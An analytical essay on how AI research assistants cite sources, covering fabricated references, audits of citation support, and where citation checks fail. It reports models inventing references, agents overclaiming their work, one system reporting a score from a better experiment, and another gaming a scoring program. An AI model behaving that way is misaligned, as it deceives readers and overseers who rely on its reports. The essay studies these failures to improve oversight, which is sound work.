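In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain that it had published nine months earlier. 李 and 梅 report that the authors asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and did not check the output. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The commentary also contained an AI-generated figure, which the journal's rules forbid. The authors may well have had real sources, but the model fabricated references during a clerical task that a simple program could have done correctly by looking up each number.

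A report on customer service by the consultancy KPMG cited mostly real sources, but GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only 5 of its 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 were garbled versions of real sources, and 12 were too vague to identify. One citation, for a claim that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, led to a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. UBS, the NHS and other organisations disputed what the report said about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. Tech Edition's *KPMG withdraws AI report after investigation uncovers widespread inaccuracies* reports that KPMG withdrew the report.

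GPTZero also judged whether each identifiable source supported its claim.

| Citation | Supports | Partly supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The accurate citations supported their claims no better than the garbled ones did. Five is a tiny sample, but an overseer who checked only whether the references were correct would have approved four citations that did not fully support their claims.

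### Why reviewers missed the easiest check

Reviewers who can judge a proof or an experiment can also search for a cited title, but they lack the time and incentive. Checking 50 references at three minutes each takes two and a half hours, and reviewers are volunteers who get little credit for doing it.

Checking a few of a paper's references can easily miss a fabrication, because about nine in ten affected papers in both the *Lancet* and NeurIPS audits had only one or two. If one of a paper's 50 references is fabricated, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it. If four reviewers each do this independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 34 percent.

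A program can check a paper's whole reference list. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost at about four cents per paper in one large scan, or under $900 for all 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2025. People would still have to review the flagged references. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the technology is ready and the obstacles are institutions and cost. Publishers would have to pay for the checks and change how they work, while authors gain from publishing more papers. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cite nonexistent works had published far less than their peers before 2023 but had nearly caught up by 2025.

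Even repeated checking can miss a fabricated reference. Topaz began his audit after a chatbot inserted one into a commentary he was polishing. He knew the risk and checked the references several times but missed the fake one, which a journal editor questioned. Still, he is an exception among these cases because he checked at all, and the editor needed no special method to catch it.

Most oversight methods are meant to help a supervisor who is trying to judge something difficult, so they would have done little for reviewers who never opened the reference list. An experiment that pays people to check citations measures how many fabricated references they can catch, which may be far more than they catch in ordinary work. Reviewers could also fail to check claims about novelty or importance, and nobody could discover that later by searching a database.

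## Audits of the citations that research assistants produce

A research assistant cites pages it has retrieved, so it should invent fewer sources than a chatbot writing from memory. Audits from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm this. Most links open, and most of the pages are on the right subject. Estimates of how often those pages support the claims range from 24 to 94 percent for individual systems. Some of that range comes from real differences between systems, and some from how the researchers counted.

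### Fourteen models in the same kind of agent

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 language models web search and instructed them to write research reports with citations in a fixed format. They took the questions from BrowseComp and from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 research tasks that specialists wrote. Their software paired each citation with the sentences it covered, fetched the cited page, and ran the link, topic and support checks described earlier.

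| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
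| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on topic, but only 39 to 77 percent of citations supported their claims. GPT-5.4 had one dead link in 2,159 checks, yet the judge rejected more than half of its citations. A reader who clicked on a few links and skimmed the pages would probably notice nothing wrong.

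The ranking does not follow general ability. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, beat every OpenAI model, and Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than its predecessor. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more have to combine more passages and so mix up more facts. This is plausible, but the models they compare come from three companies and differ in many other ways.

The sample also looks smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. Opus 4.6 produced a cited report for 93.3 percent of questions, which matches 28 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. All the other success rates also fit 30 questions. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

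### What the support score measures

A claim may still be true if its citation failed the support check, because the paper does not separate claims that the cited page contradicted from claims that it did not support. Most of GPT-5.4's rejected citations could be attached to true claims whose evidence is on another page.

The support judge may also have received only the beginning of long pages. Onweller and colleagues state no limit for it, but their published procedure passes it the same fetched text as the topic judge, which was given only the first 5,000 characters. If that limit applied to both, the support judge would have rejected any claim whose evidence came after that point. The software's rule for pairing sentences with citations also wrongly fails some good citations, which could lower the scores further.

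Onweller and colleagues reviewed some of the verdicts by hand but report no rate of agreement. The scores still limit how strict the judge could have been. It accepted 76.8 percent of Opus 4.5's citations, so it can hardly have rejected more than 23.2 percent of good ones. If it rejected that many and never accepted a bad one, the true share of good citations for GPT-5.4 would be 47.7 / 76.8, or 62 percent. So even with a judge that strict, more than a third of GPT-5.4's citations failed to support their claims. This assumes that the judge was equally strict with both models, which may be false if one of them cited longer documents.

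### Why other audits report higher scores

Du and colleagues got much better results from finished products in April and May 2025. Perplexity's deep research agent had a citation accuracy of 90 percent, Grok's 84, Gemini's 81 and OpenAI's 78. Simpler models with a search tool ranged from 39 percent for one Perplexity model to 94 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In this audit, a language model extracts each statement and the URL it cites, then merges statements that take the same fact from the same page. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges whether the page contains enough evidence to support the statement. On 100 pairs of statements and pages that people had also judged, it agreed with 96 percent of their "support" verdicts and 92 percent of their "not support" verdicts. Correcting for its errors would raise OpenAI's score from 78 to only about 80 percent, so they do not explain the gap between the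 two audits.

The treatment of partial support may explain more of it. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, tested four commercial systems on 100 questions with a judge that could answer 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. They published the share of citations with full support and the average score. The rest follows from these, because

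average score = share with full support − share with no support

| System | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI comes first if only full support counts and last if partial support also counts. Full and partial support together total 78 to 91 percent, close to the range that Du and colleagues found for deep research agents. Their yes-or-no judge may therefore have accepted many partly supported claims that Onweller and colleagues' judge would have rejected. The match is loose, since Gemini's combined figure is ten points higher than its score from Du and colleagues. Several of Fan's co-authors work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and they tuned the judge on Qwen's reports.

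The best system on Perplexity's benchmark *DRACO* (2026) scored 64.6 percent for "citation quality", which is the weighted share of citation criteria that its reports met. Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each of 100 tasks, and about five of these concern citations, mainly whether the report cites the right primary documents. A report could therefore score badly even if every citation supported its claim, for example by citing news articles about a company instead of its official filings.

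The score also depends on choices that have little to do with citations. Perplexity drew the tasks from requests where users had disliked an earlier answer, and experts made a task harder if Perplexity's own system scored above 90 percent on it. Without the weights, the 64.6 percent score would be 75.1 percent. The choice of judge matters even more. The same system's overall score was 70.5 percent with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and 50.4 percent with GPT-5.2. Perplexity's product ranked first with every judge, but a company's own benchmark is weak evidence that its product is the best.

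Unsupported citations are common whichever figure is most accurate. If 20 percent of the citations in a 40-citation report were unsupported, which is near the favourable end for deep research agents, ten random checks would find at least one of the eight unsupported citations 92 percent of the time. They would still miss six on average. Researchers who want to test oversight methods on natural errors can find them easily.

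### Dead and invented addresses

An audit of whether cited pages support the claims attached to them can overstate reliability if it skips pages that don't open. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 web addresses from reports that ten systems had written for DeepResearch Bench. They requested each address and counted it as dead if the server did not answer or returned an error other than a refusal of access. Such refusals usually come from publishers that block automated visitors. They then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and called it stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it had none.

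Between 5 and 18 percent of the cited web addresses were dead, depending on the system, and between 3 and 13 percent were apparently invented. Gemini's deep research agent had the worst rates, with 18.5 percent dead and 13.3 percent invented. OpenAI's agent had 10.1 percent dead and 3.5 percent invented. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent more addresses than simpler search models, but only Gemini's results support this. Six of the eight simpler models invented more addresses than OpenAI's agent did.

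These figures suggest that Du and colleagues' audit, which gave Gemini's agent a citation accuracy of 81.4 percent, left out many dead links. If it had counted dead links as failures, nearly every working link would have had to support its claim. If it left them out, the share of all Gemini citations that both opened and supported the claim would be closer to 0.815 × 0.814, or 66 percent. This estimate is rough because one audit counted addresses and the other counted pairs of statements and addresses, and some pages may have disappeared between the two audits.

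The Wayback Machine is an imperfect test of whether a page ever existed, because its archive is incomplete. A real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented, which would inflate the measured rates of invention. Rao and colleagues nevertheless describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they excluded refusals.

They also checked 168,021 web addresses from three newer models answering questions in 32 fields. The share of dead addresses ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it reached 17.4 percent in healthcare and medicine. They took these addresses from the models' search records, which can include pages that the answer never cited, so the rates may reflect outdated search results more than the models' choice of sources.

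Rao and colleagues propose urlhealth, an 83-line program that a model can run to check the web addresses in its own citations. It labels each address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown, and the model can replace the bad ones and check again. On 435 questions, they report that the share of dead addresses fell from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1.

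The last figure looks too good, because the paper's detailed results for GPT-5.1 list 0.6 percent of addresses as dead and 1.8 percent as probably invented. The combined 2.4 percent is still a large improvement on 16 percent. The status of between 10 and 20 percent of addresses remained unknown, but when 600 of these were checked with a real browser, 89 percent led to working sites. A much weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

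Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model that replaced an invented address with any working page on the subject would get a perfect score from urlhealth. The reader might then be worse off, because a dead link at least shows that something is wrong.

### The effect of searching more

Onweller and colleagues found that citations got worse when they raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. This suggests that the citations don't fail because the assistant has read too little.

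| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations that support the claim | Claude Opus 4.6: citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The support score fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, while the link and topic scores stayed above 92 percent throughout. The researchers call this information overload. They say the models still find suitable pages but lose track of which page contained which fact.

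The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, but judging by the percentages, they were probably small. At 50 calls, for example, Opus 4.6 scored 98.0 percent for links and 61.2 percent for support, which matches 48 and 30 out of 49 citations. Every row of the table fits a sample of fewer than 150 citations, perhaps only a few reports, so one or two bad reports could explain the fall to 16.7 percent. The results also fit poorly with the main test. Opus 4.6 scored 54 percent there, lower than at any depth in this experiment, and GPT-5.4 scored 48 percent, higher than at any depth beyond two calls.

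The claims probably changed as well. A report based on two searches can make only a few claims, perhaps simple ones, while a report based on 150 can include detailed figures from long documents. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a model 5 documents and then 50, and having it write about the same facts each time. For now, the steady decline across most of the table is fair evidence that support gets worse with depth, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

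### Where errors enter

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source systems that divide the work among several agents. Searchers collect or summarise passages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that writes the chapters. The study compared sampled sentences from each agent with the input that agent had received. A sentence counted as a mistake if the input did not support it (a hallucination), if it relied on uncited material, or if its citations were missing or incomplete. An agent was not counted as at fault for faithfully repeating an earlier agent's error.

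| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied passages: mistakes | 3.8% | 6.4% | n/a |
| Searcher, summaries: mistakes | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher: mistakes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter: mistakes | n/a | 61.6% | n/a |
| Orchestrator: mistakes | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |

The agents did well when they handled one document at a time. Among the summaries, only AI-Q's search summaries combined all the pages that a search returned. Weaker models at some stages might explain part of this pattern, but MS-Agent's results are evidence against this. Its searcher ran on GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in the system, and made mistakes in 0.9 percent of its single-page summaries, while its reporter ran on the stronger GPT-5 mini and made mistakes in 61.6 percent of sentences. Combining sources therefore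 seems to be hard in itself, which makes the effect of search depth more believable.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors in the final reports back to the agent that introduced them. They attributed 84.7 percent of the errors to the orchestrator in AI-Q, 52.6 percent in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. These shares probably exaggerate the orchestrator's role, because the tracing starts with the agent that wrote the final sentence and stops at the first mistake found. If a researcher agent invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator.

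The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 31 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were citation mistakes, which better record-keeping might prevent. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, 95 percent of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached a precise, invented statistic to a real source that did not contain it. These shares are approximate, because the automatic method matched human labels for 76 percent of a sample of 50 AI-Q sentences.

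Two simple changes to AI-Q improved its citation scores. On 50 questions, giving the orchestrator the original passages instead of the researchers' notes raised citation recall from 64.5 to 69.7 percent and citation precision from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. Telling it not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so some of that gain may be chance. The changes did not noticeably affect the quality of the reports. If the gains hold up, developers could make reports easier to check, with little effect on their quality, by keeping the original passages attached to claims through to the final draft.

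### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Tests of legal research show partial improvement over a longer period. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models answering questions about federal court cases from memory hallucinated 58 to 88 percent of the time. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested commercial legal tools that retrieve real documents and found that they hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. The two studies used different questions, so the drop does not measure the effect of retrieval exactly. On the law tasks in *DRACO*, the best system of early 2026 met 90 percent of the weighted criteria, its highest score in any field. That score covers the whole answer, so it cannot be compared with an error rate.

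Retrieval now prevents most invented references, though it does not always produce relevant ones. *BizSage* (2026) checked the references in twenty literature surveys from each of several research agents. One agent had invented five references and another had invented two, while the developers' own system had invented none in 894. But about 40 percent of InternAgent-1.5's real references came from unrelated fields. The developers had an interest in finding fault with a rival, but the result shows that a system could pass an existence check while citing papers of no use to the reader.

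Companies have since replaced most of the models in these audits, and citations may now support claims more often. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes a more recent analysis of short answers instead of long reports. In Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, one claim in nine lacked support from its sources. That is better than most of the figures for long reports, as one would expect if combining many sources is the hard part.

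The audits that start from citations cannot detect what a report leaves out. *DRACO* gives some idea of how much reports omit, because experts listed the facts that a good answer to each task should state. The best system earned 68 percent of the available credit for these facts, so it omitted or misstated many of them.

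## Research claims that no citation can settle

Even a perfect citation check would miss errors in the source, and it cannot assess a claim that has no source. Research output contains many such claims, because a report that only repeated its sources would add little to them.

### Six sentences from an AI-written review

Suppose an assistant ends a review of nurse phone calls with the following paragraph. The paragraph, the trials and the researchers are all invented.

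> (1) Marlow and Teng found that weekly phone calls from a nurse cut hospital readmissions among heart-failure patients by 30 percent. (2) Okafor found that patients who receive such calls take their medication more regularly. (3) The calls therefore keep patients out of hospital by helping them take their medication more regularly. (4) We pooled all five published trials and found an average reduction of 22 percent. (5) No earlier review has compared weekly calls with monthly ones. (6) Hospitals that adopt weekly calls will recover the cost within two years, and no other change in heart-failure care matters as much.

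| Sentence | What a perfect citation check reaches | What could check the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A trial's result | All of it | Repeating the trial; searching for trials that disagree |
| 2. Another trial's result | All of it | The same |
| 3. A causal conclusion from both | Nothing, because neither article draws it | A trial designed to separate the possible causes |
| 4. The assistant's own calculation | The five figures that went into it, if the review lists them with references | Rerunning the calculation; a second search for trials |
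| 5. A claim to be first | Nothing | Searching for one earlier review that made the comparison |
| 6. A forecast and a judgement of importance | Nothing | Waiting two years for the costs; expert judgement for the importance |

The checker would pass the first two sentences and mostly ignore the other four, which cite nothing. The paragraph's citation precision would be 100 percent, but its citation recall would be only two out of six. Adding references would not fix this. If the assistant attached both articles to sentence 3, the checker would correctly report that they don't support it, whether or not the inference was sound. The easiest way to improve the score would be to delete sentences 3 to 6.

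### Sources that are wrong

Sentence 1 passes even if Marlow and Teng made a mistake, and mistakes in published papers are common. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a language-model checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper, and judged 86 substantive. The checker found only 60 percent of 90 mistakes planted as a test, so the papers probably contained more.

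Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested whether models could find serious errors. Their benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that led to corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of the errors, and only 6.1 percent of its flags matched one of them. The second figure may be too low. Son and colleagues counted every other flag as false because their case studies suggested that the papers had few further errors, but *To Err Is Human* suggests otherwise, at least for AI papers.

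Later scores are much higher. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 percent of them in a single attempt. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the hard ones, found 89.7 percent. In one paper, it constructed a counterexample to the main theorem.

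Jayaram and colleagues compare these scores with o3's 21.1 percent, which exaggerates the progress because o3's figure covers the whole benchmark, including duplicated images, none of which o3 found. Given four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6 percent of SPOT's equation and proof errors. The newer test also used a more lenient grader, as Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge, and the tool could search the web, where some of the retractions were already public. They do not report the tool's precision. In surveys at two conferences, 56 percent and 65 percent of authors who had tried an earlier version of the tool said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

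Models do worse on some other tests. In an extension of *FLAWS* (2025) beyond machine learning, language models inserted errors into papers and a filter removed the easy ones. No model located more than half of the remaining 115 errors, even with ten guesses per paper. Newer models may do better, but even they cannot find some errors by reading the paper alone. Son and colleagues left out errors that only outside data or code would reveal. If Marlow and Teng recorded some readmissions wrongly, their article could still be consistent, and only the hospital records or a new trial would show the mistake.

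### Sources that are missing

Sentence 4 depends on the word "all". Suppose the search missed two trials that found no effect. If all seven trials count equally, the average reduction falls from 22 percent to about 16, although every citation in the review remains correct.

A second, independent search can catch such omissions, and comparing the two searches gives a rough idea of how many trials both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations:

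estimated total = (found by the first search × found by the second) / found by both

If the first search finds five trials, the second finds four and three appear in both, the estimate is 5 × 4 / 3, or about seven trials. Together the searches found six, so one is probably still missing. The estimate is very uncertain with numbers this small, and it assumes that the two searches don't tend to miss the same trials. Two searches by the same assistant in the same database would overlap heavily and make the list look more complete than it is.

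*Autonomous Research Agents* notes that measures of factual accuracy miss any claim that a report omits or words too vaguely to check, so an assistant's report can score well by avoiding the hardest claims.

### Conclusions that no source states

According to the same survey, the failure that matters most in a literature review is a confident synthesis that combines several papers into a claim none of them makes. But good reviews also combine papers, so sentence 3 might be right. It could still be wrong even though both findings are true, because the nurses may have prevented readmissions by noticing symptoms early and calling a doctor. A trial could distinguish between the two explanations by giving some patients calls that only discuss medication and others calls that only ask about symptoms.

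AI systems that run their own experiments face the same problem. A system may change its method, its data and a setting at the same time, then credit the method with the whole improvement. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes how this can happen by accident. An agent plans to add a component to a model but replaces an existing one when it writes the code, so the resulting score doesn't measure the effect of the planned addition. The paper's system, XCIENTIST, records the links between sources, ideas, code and results. The records made claims easier to verify, but finding which component caused an improvement still took separate checks.

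A physical experiment does not settle why a result occurred either. When a language model plans the work in an automated laboratory, the instruments show whether a reaction occurred, but the model's explanation of it may be invented. The usual remedy is to change one thing and run the experiment again. The same method helps find the decision that caused an AI agent's error. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that rerunning the agent with one step changed identified that decision far more reliably than having a model read the record, which did little better than chance.

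### Claims to be first

One earlier review that compared weekly and monthly calls would refute sentence 5. A search that finds none only makes the sentence more likely to be true. How much more likely depends on how well the search covers earlier work that could use different terms, be written in another language or appear in the appendix of a paper on something else.

The survey examined 24 AI research systems and found that only 9, or 38 percent, described any method of checking novelty. That figure is rough. When a second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts alone, the two classifications of the novelty method matched in only 60 percent of cases.

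Asking experts whether an idea seems new is a different test, and it doesn't show whether the idea is good. According to the survey, Si and colleagues had specialists compare research ideas from a language model with those from other specialists, without knowing which were which. The specialists rated the model's ideas as more novel. When researchers later carried out ideas of both kinds, those with high novelty ratings did not hold up.

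Some benchmarks avoid relying on opinion by hiding a published paper and testing whether a system can arrive at its findings. This gives researchers an answer key, but it tests only rediscovery, because a new idea has no hidden paper to match. Real experiments don't guarantee novelty either. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) notes that an automated materials laboratory finished its work and reported its results, but other scientists later disputed or corrected its claims about novelty and yield.

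### Results of the system's own work

Sentence 4 is also a claim about what the assistant did. It may have pooled the trials correctly, made a mistake in the calculation, or never run it.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel et al., 2026) measured how often AI agents overstate their own work. The paper comes from K-Dense, a company that sells an AI system for scientists. Nine models each attempted 178 requests from the company's users, producing 1,602 results. Three language-model judges compared each answer with the files the agent had left and a record of its actions. They tagged an answer for "overclaiming" if it overstated the quality, completeness or certainty of the work.

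The judges applied this tag in 31.4 percent of their assessments. The rate ranged from 6.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 68.2 percent for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and general quality did not fully explain the differences. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna received similar overall scores, but the judges applied the tag in 32.6 percent of assessments of Claude and 9.7 percent of assessments of Luna.

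The judges often disagreed. At least one of them tagged 54.4 percent of the results for overclaiming, but all three tagged only 12.9 percent. No human checked their verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges, and it was the strictest of the three but much more lenient with its own work. This favouritism cannot explain the gap between the best and worst models. Even if Sol never tagged its own answers and tagged every one of Gemini's, the other two judges must have tagged, on average, at most 10 percent of Sol's answers and at least 52 percent of Gemini's.

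The judges tagged bad citations in only 2.9 percent of assessments, counting both invented sources and real ones that did not support the claim. They tagged overclaiming about ten times as often, but that ratio may overstate the difference, since the audits of deployed assistants found a far higher rate of unsupported citations. Brueckner and colleagues gave the judges tools for reading files and running commands but mention no search tool, so the judges probably opened few of the cited pages.

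Anyone who wants to check a result directly has to repeat the work. Of the 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 20 (83 percent) have public code, but only 9 (38 percent) have public random seeds or execution records, which are needed to reproduce a particular run. Nobody tested whether the code works.

Even a result that reproduces exactly can mislead if the system reports only its best attempt. Suppose it runs 20 independent analyses of random data, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing to show an effect. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the system publishes only that analysis, with its code and seed, anyone can reproduce it. For this reason, *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* proposes that systems record both the result and how they selected it.

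### ScientistOne's chain of evidence

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a citation to experiments. Under its standard, every claim in a paper must be traceable through recorded steps to its evidence. A statement about earlier work must trace to a real publication that says the same thing, a number to the output of an experiment, and a description of a method to the code. A conclusion must follow from other claims that meet the standard.

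The research system ScientistOne reads up to 100 papers in full before it runs experiments. It then drafts a summary in which each factual claim is tagged with a reference, a score or a line in the experiment log. A program confirms that the tagged item exists and that reported scores match, while a language model looks for contradictions and exaggeration. The system corrects the draft, writes the paper and checks each claim again. It compares statements about earlier work with the abstracts of the cited papers. Of 639 numbers in the papers it wrote, 627 matched the log to within 5 percent.

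Meng and colleagues compared it with four other systems on five problems in computer engineering, each with a program that scores solutions. Each system wrote 15 papers. Scores on one problem depend on the hardware, so the test of reported scores excludes that problem and covers 12 papers per system.

| System | Invented references | Papers whose score reproduced | Papers whose method matched the code |
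|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

Clean references did not go with trustworthy results. AI Scientist-v2 invented no references, but fewer than half of its scores reproduced. In four of the seven failures, the model writing the paper had taken its score from a different experiment, usually one with a better result. One paper reported 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. DeepScientist invented a fifth of its references, yet nearly all its scores reproduced. Five systems are too few to establish a pattern, and Meng and colleagues had to adapt four of them to problems their developers had not designed them for. Some of AutoResearchClaw's failures occurred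 only because files were missing when the researchers reran its code. Still, an overseer who used references to choose between AI Scientist-v2 and DeepScientist would have trusted the system whose scores reproduced less often.

ScientistOne's own papers show that a complete chain guarantees little. In one run, the system's program scored well by exploiting a gap in the scoring program, which checked how much data a table held but not whether values stayed in the right columns. The score was reproducible and four of five language-model judges found nothing wrong, so the audit recorded no violation. Another paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but its code was an ordinary routing method that never called one. The audit caught that mismatch, but the system's own checks had missed it.

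The audit also covers less than the standard does. It tests whether references exist but not whether they support the claims, and it does not test conclusions. Meng and colleagues exclude novelty and significance. They found that some weaker papers contained vague praise, such as "near-optimal", which the system's checks had not fully caught. In the invented review, their method would help most with sentence 4. It could show which figures the assistant pooled and that the calculation gives 22 percent, but not that there were only five trials.

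### Forecasts and judgements of importance

The first half of sentence 6 is a forecast that will eventually prove right or wrong, but a hospital has to decide before then. A reader can check the evidence for a forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong when the evidence is good. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes ForeSci, a test in which agents cited the right evidence and still predicted the wrong target for research. An overseer could test an assistant on past questions whose answers became known only after its training ended, and use its record to decide how far to trust the next forecast. That record is less useful if the new question is unlike the old ones.

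Waiting will not settle whether a change "matters as much" as any other. Even in mathematics, where a computer can check whether a proof is correct, the survey reports that models' judgements of which results are interesting differ from people's. Expert judgement is the usual substitute, but reviewers notice different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and three AI systems commented mostly on different paragraphs of the same papers. Using both might catch more problems, but agreement between them would be a poor test of either one's judgement.

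### Where citations stand among other checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* ranks these checks in eight tiers. A check ranks higher if passing it is better evidence that the claim is true, and if it is harder for a system to pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| I | A program that verifies formal proofs | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that a computer can run | Coding |
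| III | A physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories |
| IV | Comparison with cited sources | Deep research and literature reviews |
| V | A substitute measure or learned reward | Systems that improve against their own score |
| VI | Human expert judgement | Work shared between people and AI |
| VII | Agreement among agents, or activity logs | Systems with several agents |
| VIII | A model's own opinion | Language-model judges |

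The survey ranks citations fourth, above human experts, because an AI system can mislead an expert more easily than it can fake an independent check. That reason is convincing for checking that a reference exists, which a program can do and which arguably belongs nearer the second tier. It is less convincing for checking that the reference supports the claim, because a person or a language model usually judges that, which would put it in the sixth or eighth tier. The survey is also not entirely consistent, since its section on medical research treats evidence from sources as one of the weak signals near the bottom, on the grounds that a correct citation does not make the conclusion correct.

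The ladder also ranks checks only by how far to trust them, not by how much of a report they cover. A citation check gives fairly reliable verdicts on two of the six sentences in the invented paragraph. A cardiologist could assess all six, though less reliably, and might be the only one to object that sentence 3 does not follow.

The survey applies the ladder to individual claims because one system can make claims that need very different checks. According to the survey, the best-supported claim often makes weaker ones beside it seem more credible. A reader who looks up Marlow and Teng and finds the 30 percent figure may then trust the forecast five sentences later, even though nothing they have checked supports it.

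### Breaking the claims into parts

Supporters of decomposition can reasonably reply that few of these claims are entirely uncheckable, so an overseer could require the assistant to divide them into parts and check each one. This works better on the invented paragraph than one might expect.

For sentence 3, suppose the sources show that 24 percent of patients without calls return to hospital within a year. The calls raise the share who take their medication regularly from 60 to 70 percent. Regular takers have a 20 percent chance of readmission and the others have a 30 percent chance. If better medication use were the only benefit, the readmission rate with calls would be

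0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 30% = 23%

A 30 percent reduction would take the rate from 24 to about 17 percent. Medication therefore accounts for only about one seventh of the improvement, even if regular medication is the whole reason the first group does better. Every figure in this calculation could have a citation, and together the figures show that sentence 3 is mostly wrong.

The forecast in sentence 6 also fails. If each call costs $20, a year of weekly calls for 100 patients costs $104,000. At $15,000 per readmission, a 30 percent reduction saves about $108,000 a year, slightly more than the calls cost. But the review's average reduction is 22 percent, which saves only about $79,000, so the hospital would lose money every year. Checking each citation separately would not have exposed this, but a reader with all the figures could find it in a few minutes.

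Splitting a claim helps less when the claim depends on the assistant having missed nothing. For sentence 5, the assistant can list its searches and show that none of the reviews it found compared weekly with monthly calls. A checker can confirm every item on that list, but not that the list is complete. Sentence 4 still has the same weakness after someone has verified the five figures and the calculation.

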